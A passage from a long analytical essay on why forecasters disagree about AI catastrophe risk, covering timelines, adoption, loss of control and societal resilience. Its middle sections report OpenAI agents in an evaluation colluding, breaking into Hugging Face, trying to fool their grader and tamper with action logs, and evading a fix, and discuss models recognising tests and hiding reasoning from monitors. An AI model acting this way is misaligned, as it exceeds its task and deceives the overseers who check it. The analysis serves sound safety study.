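The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold between the two projects, even though half the time to 2030 had passed. But the two projects recruited different people, so the expert figure may have fallen because the institute recruited less worried experts the second time. If so, part of the 2022 gap came from recruitment. The 2026 answers also predate that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents, which may have changed some respondents' estimates.

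The panel also gave forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The gap between those two forecasts was larger than any gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

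### Which causes make up the gap

AI accounted for most of the disagreement about global catastrophe in the tournament. The experts' total was 11 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', and their figure for AI was 10 points higher. For extinction, the totals were 5 points apart, with AI accounting for about 2.6 points and nuclear war for half a point. Engineered pathogens probably explain much of the rest, since the superforecasters gave them almost no chance of causing extinction. These shares are approximate because medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total.

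Comparing the superforecasters directly with Ord gives a similar order.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |

AI accounts for a little over half of the difference between the two estimates, and engineered pandemics for about a fifth. Most of the rest comes from Ord's two catch-all categories, for unforeseen and other human-made risks. The two estimates are nearly the same on nuclear war, and natural disasters contribute almost nothing to the difference. Some of the difference on AI comes from definitions, since only Ord's figure includes futures in which people survive but no longer hold power.

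Splitting the gap by cause can make the disagreement look more technical than it is. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, though these subjects share little science. Their general beliefs about how fragile civilisation is, or how well institutions cope, may explain this better than any technical judgement.

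## How soon powerful AI arrives and how fast it changes the world

AI accounts for more than half of the difference between Ord's estimate and the superforecasters', and much of the public debate about AI concerns timing. "Fast AI" can mean that powerful AI will arrive soon, that it will then speed up AI research, or that the results will spread quickly through the economy. Someone can believe one of these and doubt the others. Cowen wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model already counted as artificial general intelligence, yet he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth.

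### Forecasts of the arrival date

The best-known early dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they had knowingly traded some plausibility for detail.

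The group forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so capable that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so it would certainly count as powerful AI.

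In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo thought that AI had made programmers at leading companies about twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. He expected an Automated Coder when the speed-up reached 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If AI makes programmers only 4% faster today, roughly the lowest figure he considers plausible, the gain is 25 times smaller, but the date is only about two years later, in the spring of 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay the date by almost as much, so the forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the size of today's gain.

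The group also uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and the tasks are mostly in software. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an outside summary from October 2026, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year.

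These measurements are getting less reliable as models improve. According to Metavert, several newer models have no published horizon, and reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) concluded that public models were still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that their progress was getting harder to measure.

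In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that tidy test tasks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives task lengths 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. METR had expected some discrepancy, because an expert who knows a project can work up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer.

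A constant 33-fold gap would push the forecast dates back by about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's rate. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that figure doubled only once a year, AI would take about seven years to get from 16-minute tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour week. Predictions for 2027 would then be wrong, but most of the century would still remain for powerful AI to arrive.

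### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI could improve much faster once it does AI research itself. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose each doubling of cumulative research makes software 2^r times as efficient, and AI does all the research, so the amount of research done per month rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the second takes about four months and the third takes three. If r is 0.5, the second and third take 12 and 24 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. In practice, research also requires chips for experiments, and a shortage of them would weaken this feedback between better software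 and faster research.

The best outside evidence on how far this process has gone comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). One of METR's estimates was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

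METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

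Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. Those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

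Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, progress could speed up by much less. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that more code need not mean equally faster research if other steps are the bottleneck. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project twelvefold and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. As AI improves, the unchanged half takes up a larger share of the project's time, unless AI learns to do that half too.

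Naam also argues that the whole field may not have sped up as much as Anthropic, because much of Anthropic's acceleration came while it was catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding makes it harder to establish how much AI contributed. It doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in every other input.

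### How the early forecasts changed

During 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder as mid-2028, compared with late 2029 three months before. In August the group judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and it changed its forecasts only slightly.

METR's report changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. The 0.7 is roughly 80% of a 0.9 increase, because METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately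 slows development.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on research per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
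| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and several use its employees' reports or METR's estimate. The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused half of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.15, not 1.7. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. A result this unexpected is a reason to check the measurement as well as revise the model.

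Other people who worry about AI changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warned that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

### How quickly AI spreads through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They describe what they consider the median outcome but don't attach probabilities to it.

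One argument for gradual change is that AI affects the economy in stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then have to build products with it, people have to start using those products, and organisations have to change how they work. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't cause an equally sudden change in the economy.

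Developing an AI product can be slow because mistakes can cause serious harm. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, since each improvement had to be safe enough for the road before engineers could collect the data for the next one. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Much of what workers know also isn't written down, and AI companies can't easily collect it.

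Adoption then takes longer still. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by just swapping steam engines for electric motors. To gain more, they had to redesign their buildings around the production line, reorganise the work and train people differently, which they learned to do by trial and error.

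Cowen argues that when AI speeds up one step of a process, the remaining steps limit the whole. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. Instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to seven, and it could fall further only if testing or approval got faster. Across the economy, as AI makes some goods very cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on things it improves slowly, which Cowen expects to include much of health care, education and government. Growth therefore depends increasingly on the slowest sectors. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would still make people about 45% richer by 2100 than they would otherwise have been.

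The evidence on adoption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a now-dated survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers are buying much more AI, though revenue doesn't measure how much more they produce with it. Eightfold annual growth for three years would multiply revenue by 512, so either growth will slow soon or AI will become a large part of the economy.

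METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large, so surveys like this don't settle how fast AI is changing the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals while the AI Futures Project is right about AI companies. Programmers at those companies can use a new model as soon as it exists, and they can test much of its work automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve its own methods without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They say their conclusion would still hold if it did, because they expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from its use in the world.

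Estimates of catastrophe depend partly on whether AI can do serious harm before it is widely adopted. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation, so they did harm before any customer had adopted them. The harm was limited, but slow adoption would not have prevented it. Slow economic growth is therefore better evidence that ordinary life will change little than that AI will be safe.

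### How much of the gap timing can explain

The risk from powerful AI this century is the product of two probabilities:

risk = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, if it arrives).

If two people both think powerful AI is at least 80% likely to arrive, their estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of at most 1.25 (1/0.8). Suppose one puts the total risk at 8% and the other at 1%. Even if the first is certain that powerful AI will arrive and the second gives it an 80% chance, their estimates of the risk if it arrives are 8% and 1.25%, which still differ by more than a factor of six.

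The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion, because assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters only from about ninefold to sixfold. Moving the expected date from 2030 to 2027, as Lifland did for a Superhuman AI Researcher, makes even less difference, because someone who expects powerful AI in either year already thinks it will almost certainly exist by 2100.

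If powerful AI arrives earlier, existential risk this century can be higher because there are more years in which something could go wrong. Assuming a constant risk of 0.1% a year after arrival, the total risk by 2100 is about 7% for arrival in 2027 and 5% for arrival in 2050.

The speed of change probably matters more than the arrival date, because it affects how much time people have to respond. If a safety standard takes three years to write and AI is improving at twice its old rate, AI advances as much in that time as it used to in six years. Suppose two people accept the 2026 expert panel's figures for a global catastrophe from AI, 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore the scenarios in between. One who gives rapid progress a 75% chance gets a total risk of 8%, while one who gives it a 10% chance gets 2.8%, an almost threefold difference that comes entirely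 from their forecasts of speed.

However, fast progress doesn't mean that today's systems are likely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, although it said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The larger worry is what automated research will produce next and whether people can control it.

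The progress movement began by complaining that science and growth had slowed, but some of its advocates now think AI is advancing very quickly. This should raise the risk estimates of anyone who used to doubt that powerful AI would arrive. Someone who gave it a 30% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.6%. If she now considers its arrival almost certain, her estimate should rise to nearly 2%, unless she has also become more confident that it will be safe.

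It is hard to tell whether progress advocates have made this adjustment, because few of them had given a probability of catastrophe. Crawford became much more impressed by AI between 2025 and March 2026, but he published no probability before or after. Superforecasters are an imperfect stand-in for progress advocates. Their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold between 2022 and 2026, while their estimate for 2100 hardly changed. Different people answered each time, but this is roughly what one would expect from forecasters who had always thought powerful AI would come this century and now expect it sooner.

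## Whether very capable AI would stay under human control

People who agree that powerful AI is coming still disagree about whether it would cause a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the risk even when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive. Much of that disagreement is probably about loss of control, in which AI systems act at scale against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them.

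People who give high estimates tend to think that developers are building a new kind of agent, and that nobody can yet reliably set its goals or check what they are. People who give low estimates tend to think of AI as a product. They expect it to have faults, some of them serious, that companies will find and fix as engineers did with boilers and aircraft. Both sides expect many small failures, so occasional misbehavior by AI systems doesn't show who is right. They disagree about how the failures will change as AI becomes more capable.

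### Accidents, corporations and species

Each side relies on comparing AI with more familiar things. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, Crawford discussed how such analogies cause disagreement. Three comparisons are common, and they lead to different forecasts.

The most reassuring kind of AI failure resembles an industrial accident. An exploding chemical plant has no aim and does not resist the people who repair it. If AI fails like this, its failures will be varied and mostly unrelated, and engineers will learn something from each one. Total harm could still grow, because it equals the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and the damage per failure. If people use AI for a thousand times as many tasks, the failure rate falls a hundredfold, and each failure does ten times the damage, then total harm rises a hundredfold.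 But it would probably rise gradually, and people would see it in the statistics.

Other people compare AI to a corporation or a market. A company pursues profit, which only partly matches what society wants. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at finding loopholes, and its failures become harder to detect. Societies have nevertheless kept companies under rough control for centuries with laws, audits and competition, and Crawford's picture of humanity as a board of directors assumes that something similar will work for AI. The comparison is weakest where control depends on people inside the company who can refuse orders or go to the police, because a company staffed by AI might have no such people.

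The most alarming comparison likens very capable AI to a new species. Gorillas depend on human decisions for their survival, even though hardly anyone wishes them harm. A species weaker than its rivals has little to gain from open conflict, so on this view AI systems might cause few serious problems until they could win, and then cause a very large one. If so, a good safety record would be poor evidence of future safety. However, evolution shaped animals to survive and reproduce, whereas developers choose how to train a model and can copy it, study it and switch it off.

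The comparisons also differ on whether failures happen together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the agents fail independently, about ten misbehave each day, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If they are copies with a shared flaw that the same conditions trigger, all 1,000 might misbehave on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, but only the simultaneous failures could overwhelm the people in charge.

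### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had reduced their safeguards for the test. An internal research model carried out most of the activity.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that graded them. About 700 agents joined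 the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly an attempt to find out how that program worked.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The group had some features of a corporation. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, other agents delegated parts of them, and rules set who owned a project and who could veto a step. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

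Several details of the incident support the view that AI is a new kind of agent. The agents only had to pass a test, yet they gathered passwords, computing access and allies because these were useful for passing it. This is a small example of Carlsmith's premise that power helps with almost any goal. OpenAI found in its technical report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. CyberScoop reported in its news article *OpenAI* that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

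Fixing the fault also failed to end the behaviour, because the agents still tended to look for faults. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found, then resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

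Other details support the view that AI is a product with faults that people can fix. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests that broken tasks were a specific cause of the problem, and a company can remove them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from its products reduced the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The company also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

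OpenAI ran those experiments itself, after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If 10% of 10,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, ten still would after the reduction, and in July the main message board began when a single agent asked for help.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted somewhat cautiously. That is evidence against malice, but the argument that AI might seek power doesn't require malice. An agent that does harm only because it helps it achieve a goal could do much more harm if that would help.

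The damage was limited. The agents copied four private code repositories and reached some of Hugging Face's production systems, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. People stopped the agents, so the incident falls short of loss of control. This fits the product view, but the incident is mainly evidence about how capable the models of mid-2026 were, and hardly anyone who gives a high estimate had claimed that those models would be unstoppable. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

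Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If AI fails like industrial machinery, there should be many more warnings of increasing size. It is more plausible that this was the last warning if future agents become good enough to hide their misbehaviour, or if the next failure is too large to recover from.

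This kind of incident is probably not limited to one company's tests. METR links to a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. OpenAI links to the institute's work on cheating by leading models in evaluations. More cases strengthen the evidence that the problem is common, but both sides can accept that it is.

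How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose a person was 90% confident in the product view. She thinks an incident like this had a 50% chance of happening by now if that view is right and an 80% chance if AI is a new kind of agent. She should now be about 85% confident in the product view. The agents' consistency and the failure of OpenAI's first repair might justify a bigger change, while the broken tasks and missing safeguards might justify a smaller one.

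### Models that recognise tests

Anyone who treats AI as a product relies on testing it before release, which is harder if a model can recognize tests. Apollo Research had this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model recognises the test. Recognising a test isn't dangerous in itself, because many tests look artificial and a model with harmless goals might recognise them too.

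Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has dangerous goals. A test would expose 90% of dangerous models if they didn't recognise it, and safe models always pass. A model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test exposes 18% of them, and a model that passes has a 17% chance of being dangerous, although the company sees the same result as in the first case.

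The July agents knew they were in an evaluation and misbehaved anyway, so a model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. They did adapt to what they expected the grader to check. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to tamper with them on a small scale. As far as METR could tell from their reasoning, these agents wanted to fool the automated grader and had no plan to deceive people. But OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get past.

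OpenAI points out that the agents described these attempts very explicitly in their written reasoning. This favours the product view for now, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect such an attempt even when the agent's actions look harmless. The advantage would disappear if later models learned to omit evidence of such attempts from their written reasoning.

### Random errors and wrong goals

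The strongest experimental support for the industrial accident comparison comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI systems fail because they consistently do the wrong thing or because they do different things each time. To measure this, they gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

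Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the random part. If a model chooses the same wrong answer 30 times, its error is all bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, part of its error is variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that were random. This was partly because hard tasks take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest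 ones, although the second trend was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily. The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause unpredictable accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

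Growing time horizons support Crawford's doubt that this will last, because a model that completes a 12-hour task has to keep working towards the same goal. The paper's results are still compatible with his point, because a model can become much more reliable even as a larger share of its remaining error is random. For example, if a model's total error falls from 100 to 10 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%, its random error falls from 50 to 8 and its consistent error falls from 50 to 2.

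Random and systematic errors also need different remedies. Averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance by a factor of 32 but leaves the bias unchanged. Random mistakes are therefore easier to correct, at least when an agent can try again, which it often can't do after sending a payment or deleting a file.

The paper has a more important limit, which its authors acknowledge. They chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias from the faulty objective will come to dominate as models improve. The July incident looks like such a case, because training had rewarded cheating and more than 90% of the established agents on the message board joined the attack. The agents influenced one another, so their choices weren't independent samples, and nobody has calculated the paper's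 measure for them. Still, hundreds of agents working for days towards a common aim don't look much like a random accident. The paper supports the product view in cases where developers can specify what they want, which is harder for a long, open-ended job than for a science question.

### AI systems that do safety research

If AI can make AI safer, faster progress might also bring faster safety fixes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, provides the best evidence for this. The researchers had AI systems look for training methods and data that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's rules.

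The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the AI systems had not used, in longer conversations used to audit the models' behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

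The comparison favoured the AI systems, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results. Even so, the result is good evidence that once people can measure a fault, they may soon be able to reduce it cheaply. But the study's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the other side mainly fears failures that nobody has described or can measure.

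*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this kind of research could go wrong even if the AI doing it had no bad intentions. Much of the work of making a more capable model safe involves judgements that are hard to check. The AI could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe model. The risk accumulates if each generation of AI helps to align the next. With a 5% chance of such an error in each generation, the chance of at least one in ten generations is about 40%.

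METR ran into a mild version of the problem. Its investigators had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators took some time to notice. It also sometimes described an agent's deceptive behaviour too charitably. METR found no case in which the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators also said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Crawford's proposal that different AI models should oversee one another would reduce the risk of collusion, but people would still have to judge reports they don't have time to check.

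### Observations that would separate the two views

Researchers could test the two views by training a model against one kind of misbehaviour and then looking for related kinds that nobody had trained against. If the related kinds also became rarer in each more capable model, that would support the product view. The other view would be supported if they persisted or became more skilful while the targeted kind disappeared. A falling number of known failures would be weaker evidence, because companies will fix the failures they can see whichever view is right.

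According to The Decoder, METR also wants independent investigators to determine after an incident, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. Gradual growth and a lasting remedy would suggest an engineering problem, while a sudden change, or a remedy that works only until the next model, would suggest that earlier models are a poor guide to later ones.

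Researchers could also repeat the *Hot Mess* experiments on current models, using deliberately faulty rewards. If more capable models pursued the faulty reward more consistently, Crawford's doubt would be justified. Or researchers could train a model to have a secret goal and ask auditors to find it. If auditors kept succeeding as models became more capable, people who give high estimates should lower them. If auditors succeeded less often, people who rely on testing should raise their estimates, even if the models on sale were behaving well.

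## Whether societies would respond in time

The harm a technology does depends partly on how people respond. They can prevent a disaster, contain it once it has begun, or recover from it, and an existential catastrophe happens only if all three fail. With an engineered virus, prevention means that nobody makes or releases it, containment means stopping an outbreak before it spreads around the world, and recovery means that the survivors rebuild.

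### What the tournament implies about resilience

The medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reported from the 2022 tournament allow a rough division of the disagreement into two parts. The experts thought a global catastrophe was 2.2 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and thought that a catastrophe, if it happened, was 2.7 times as likely to end in extinction (30% against 11%). Multiplying these ratios gives the sixfold gap in their estimates of extinction, and the second ratio accounts for about 55% of that gap on a logarithmic scale. If the superforecasters had kept their 9% estimate for a catastrophe but accepted the experts' 30% chance that it would end in extinction, their estimate of extinction would have risen from 1% to 2.7%.

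This seems to show that the experts thought humanity much worse at surviving disasters. The figures for AI alone suggest otherwise.

| Cause | Gap in the chance of catastrophe | Gap in the share ending in extinction | Gap in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 2.2 times | 2.7 times | 6 times |
| AI | 5.6 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |

The two groups nearly agreed about how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. They disagreed mostly about whether one would happen, so the dispute over AI is mostly about prevention and early containment. The overall figures look different partly because the experts expected a larger share of catastrophes to come from AI, which both groups considered deadlier than nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

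The ratio of a group's medians only suggests what its individual members believe. For example, three forecasters might put catastrophe at 10%, 20% and 60%, and extinction at 6%, 2% and 6% respectively. Their medians are 20% and 6%, the same as the experts', so the ratio is again 30%. But two of the three think only a tenth of catastrophes would end in extinction, which is roughly the superforecasters' view.

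### Recovery from collapse

The tournament had no question about recovery. Its threshold for extinction was fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require the deaths of about 99.99994% of today's eight billion people. A disaster that killed 99.9% would leave eight million, perhaps about as many people as were alive when farming began. The population would return to a billion in under 500 years if it grew by 1% a year, or in almost 5,000 years if it grew by 0.1%.

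No recorded disaster is a close precedent. In Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. By his figures, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over several decades. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, which took well over a century to recover, yet Europe's towns, universities and farms kept going. This is encouraging about losses of that size, but it is little evidence of how societies would respond if nine in ten people had died and trade had stopped.

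Survivors would start with advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops, books and vast amounts of scrap metal. People also invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so inventing it probably doesn't require rare luck. William MacAskill considers recovery likely in *What We Owe the Future*, but he worries that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal that a second Industrial Revolution might need. Cowen is much gloomier about recovery from a major nuclear war.

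Beliefs about recovery can affect an estimate of existential risk as much as beliefs about war. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10% chance of a major nuclear war this century. If one thinks there is a 1% chance that the survivors never recover, she would put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, the same as Ord's estimate. If the other thinks that chance is 50%, he would put the risk at 5%.

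Recovery offers the least comfort with AI, because AI systems that had taken control would still be there and could stop people from rebuilding.

### Four earlier responses

People's record of responding to large dangers is mixed, and the time they took ranges from minutes to more than a decade.

| Danger | Start | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | 1974: chemists warn that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone | 1987: governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
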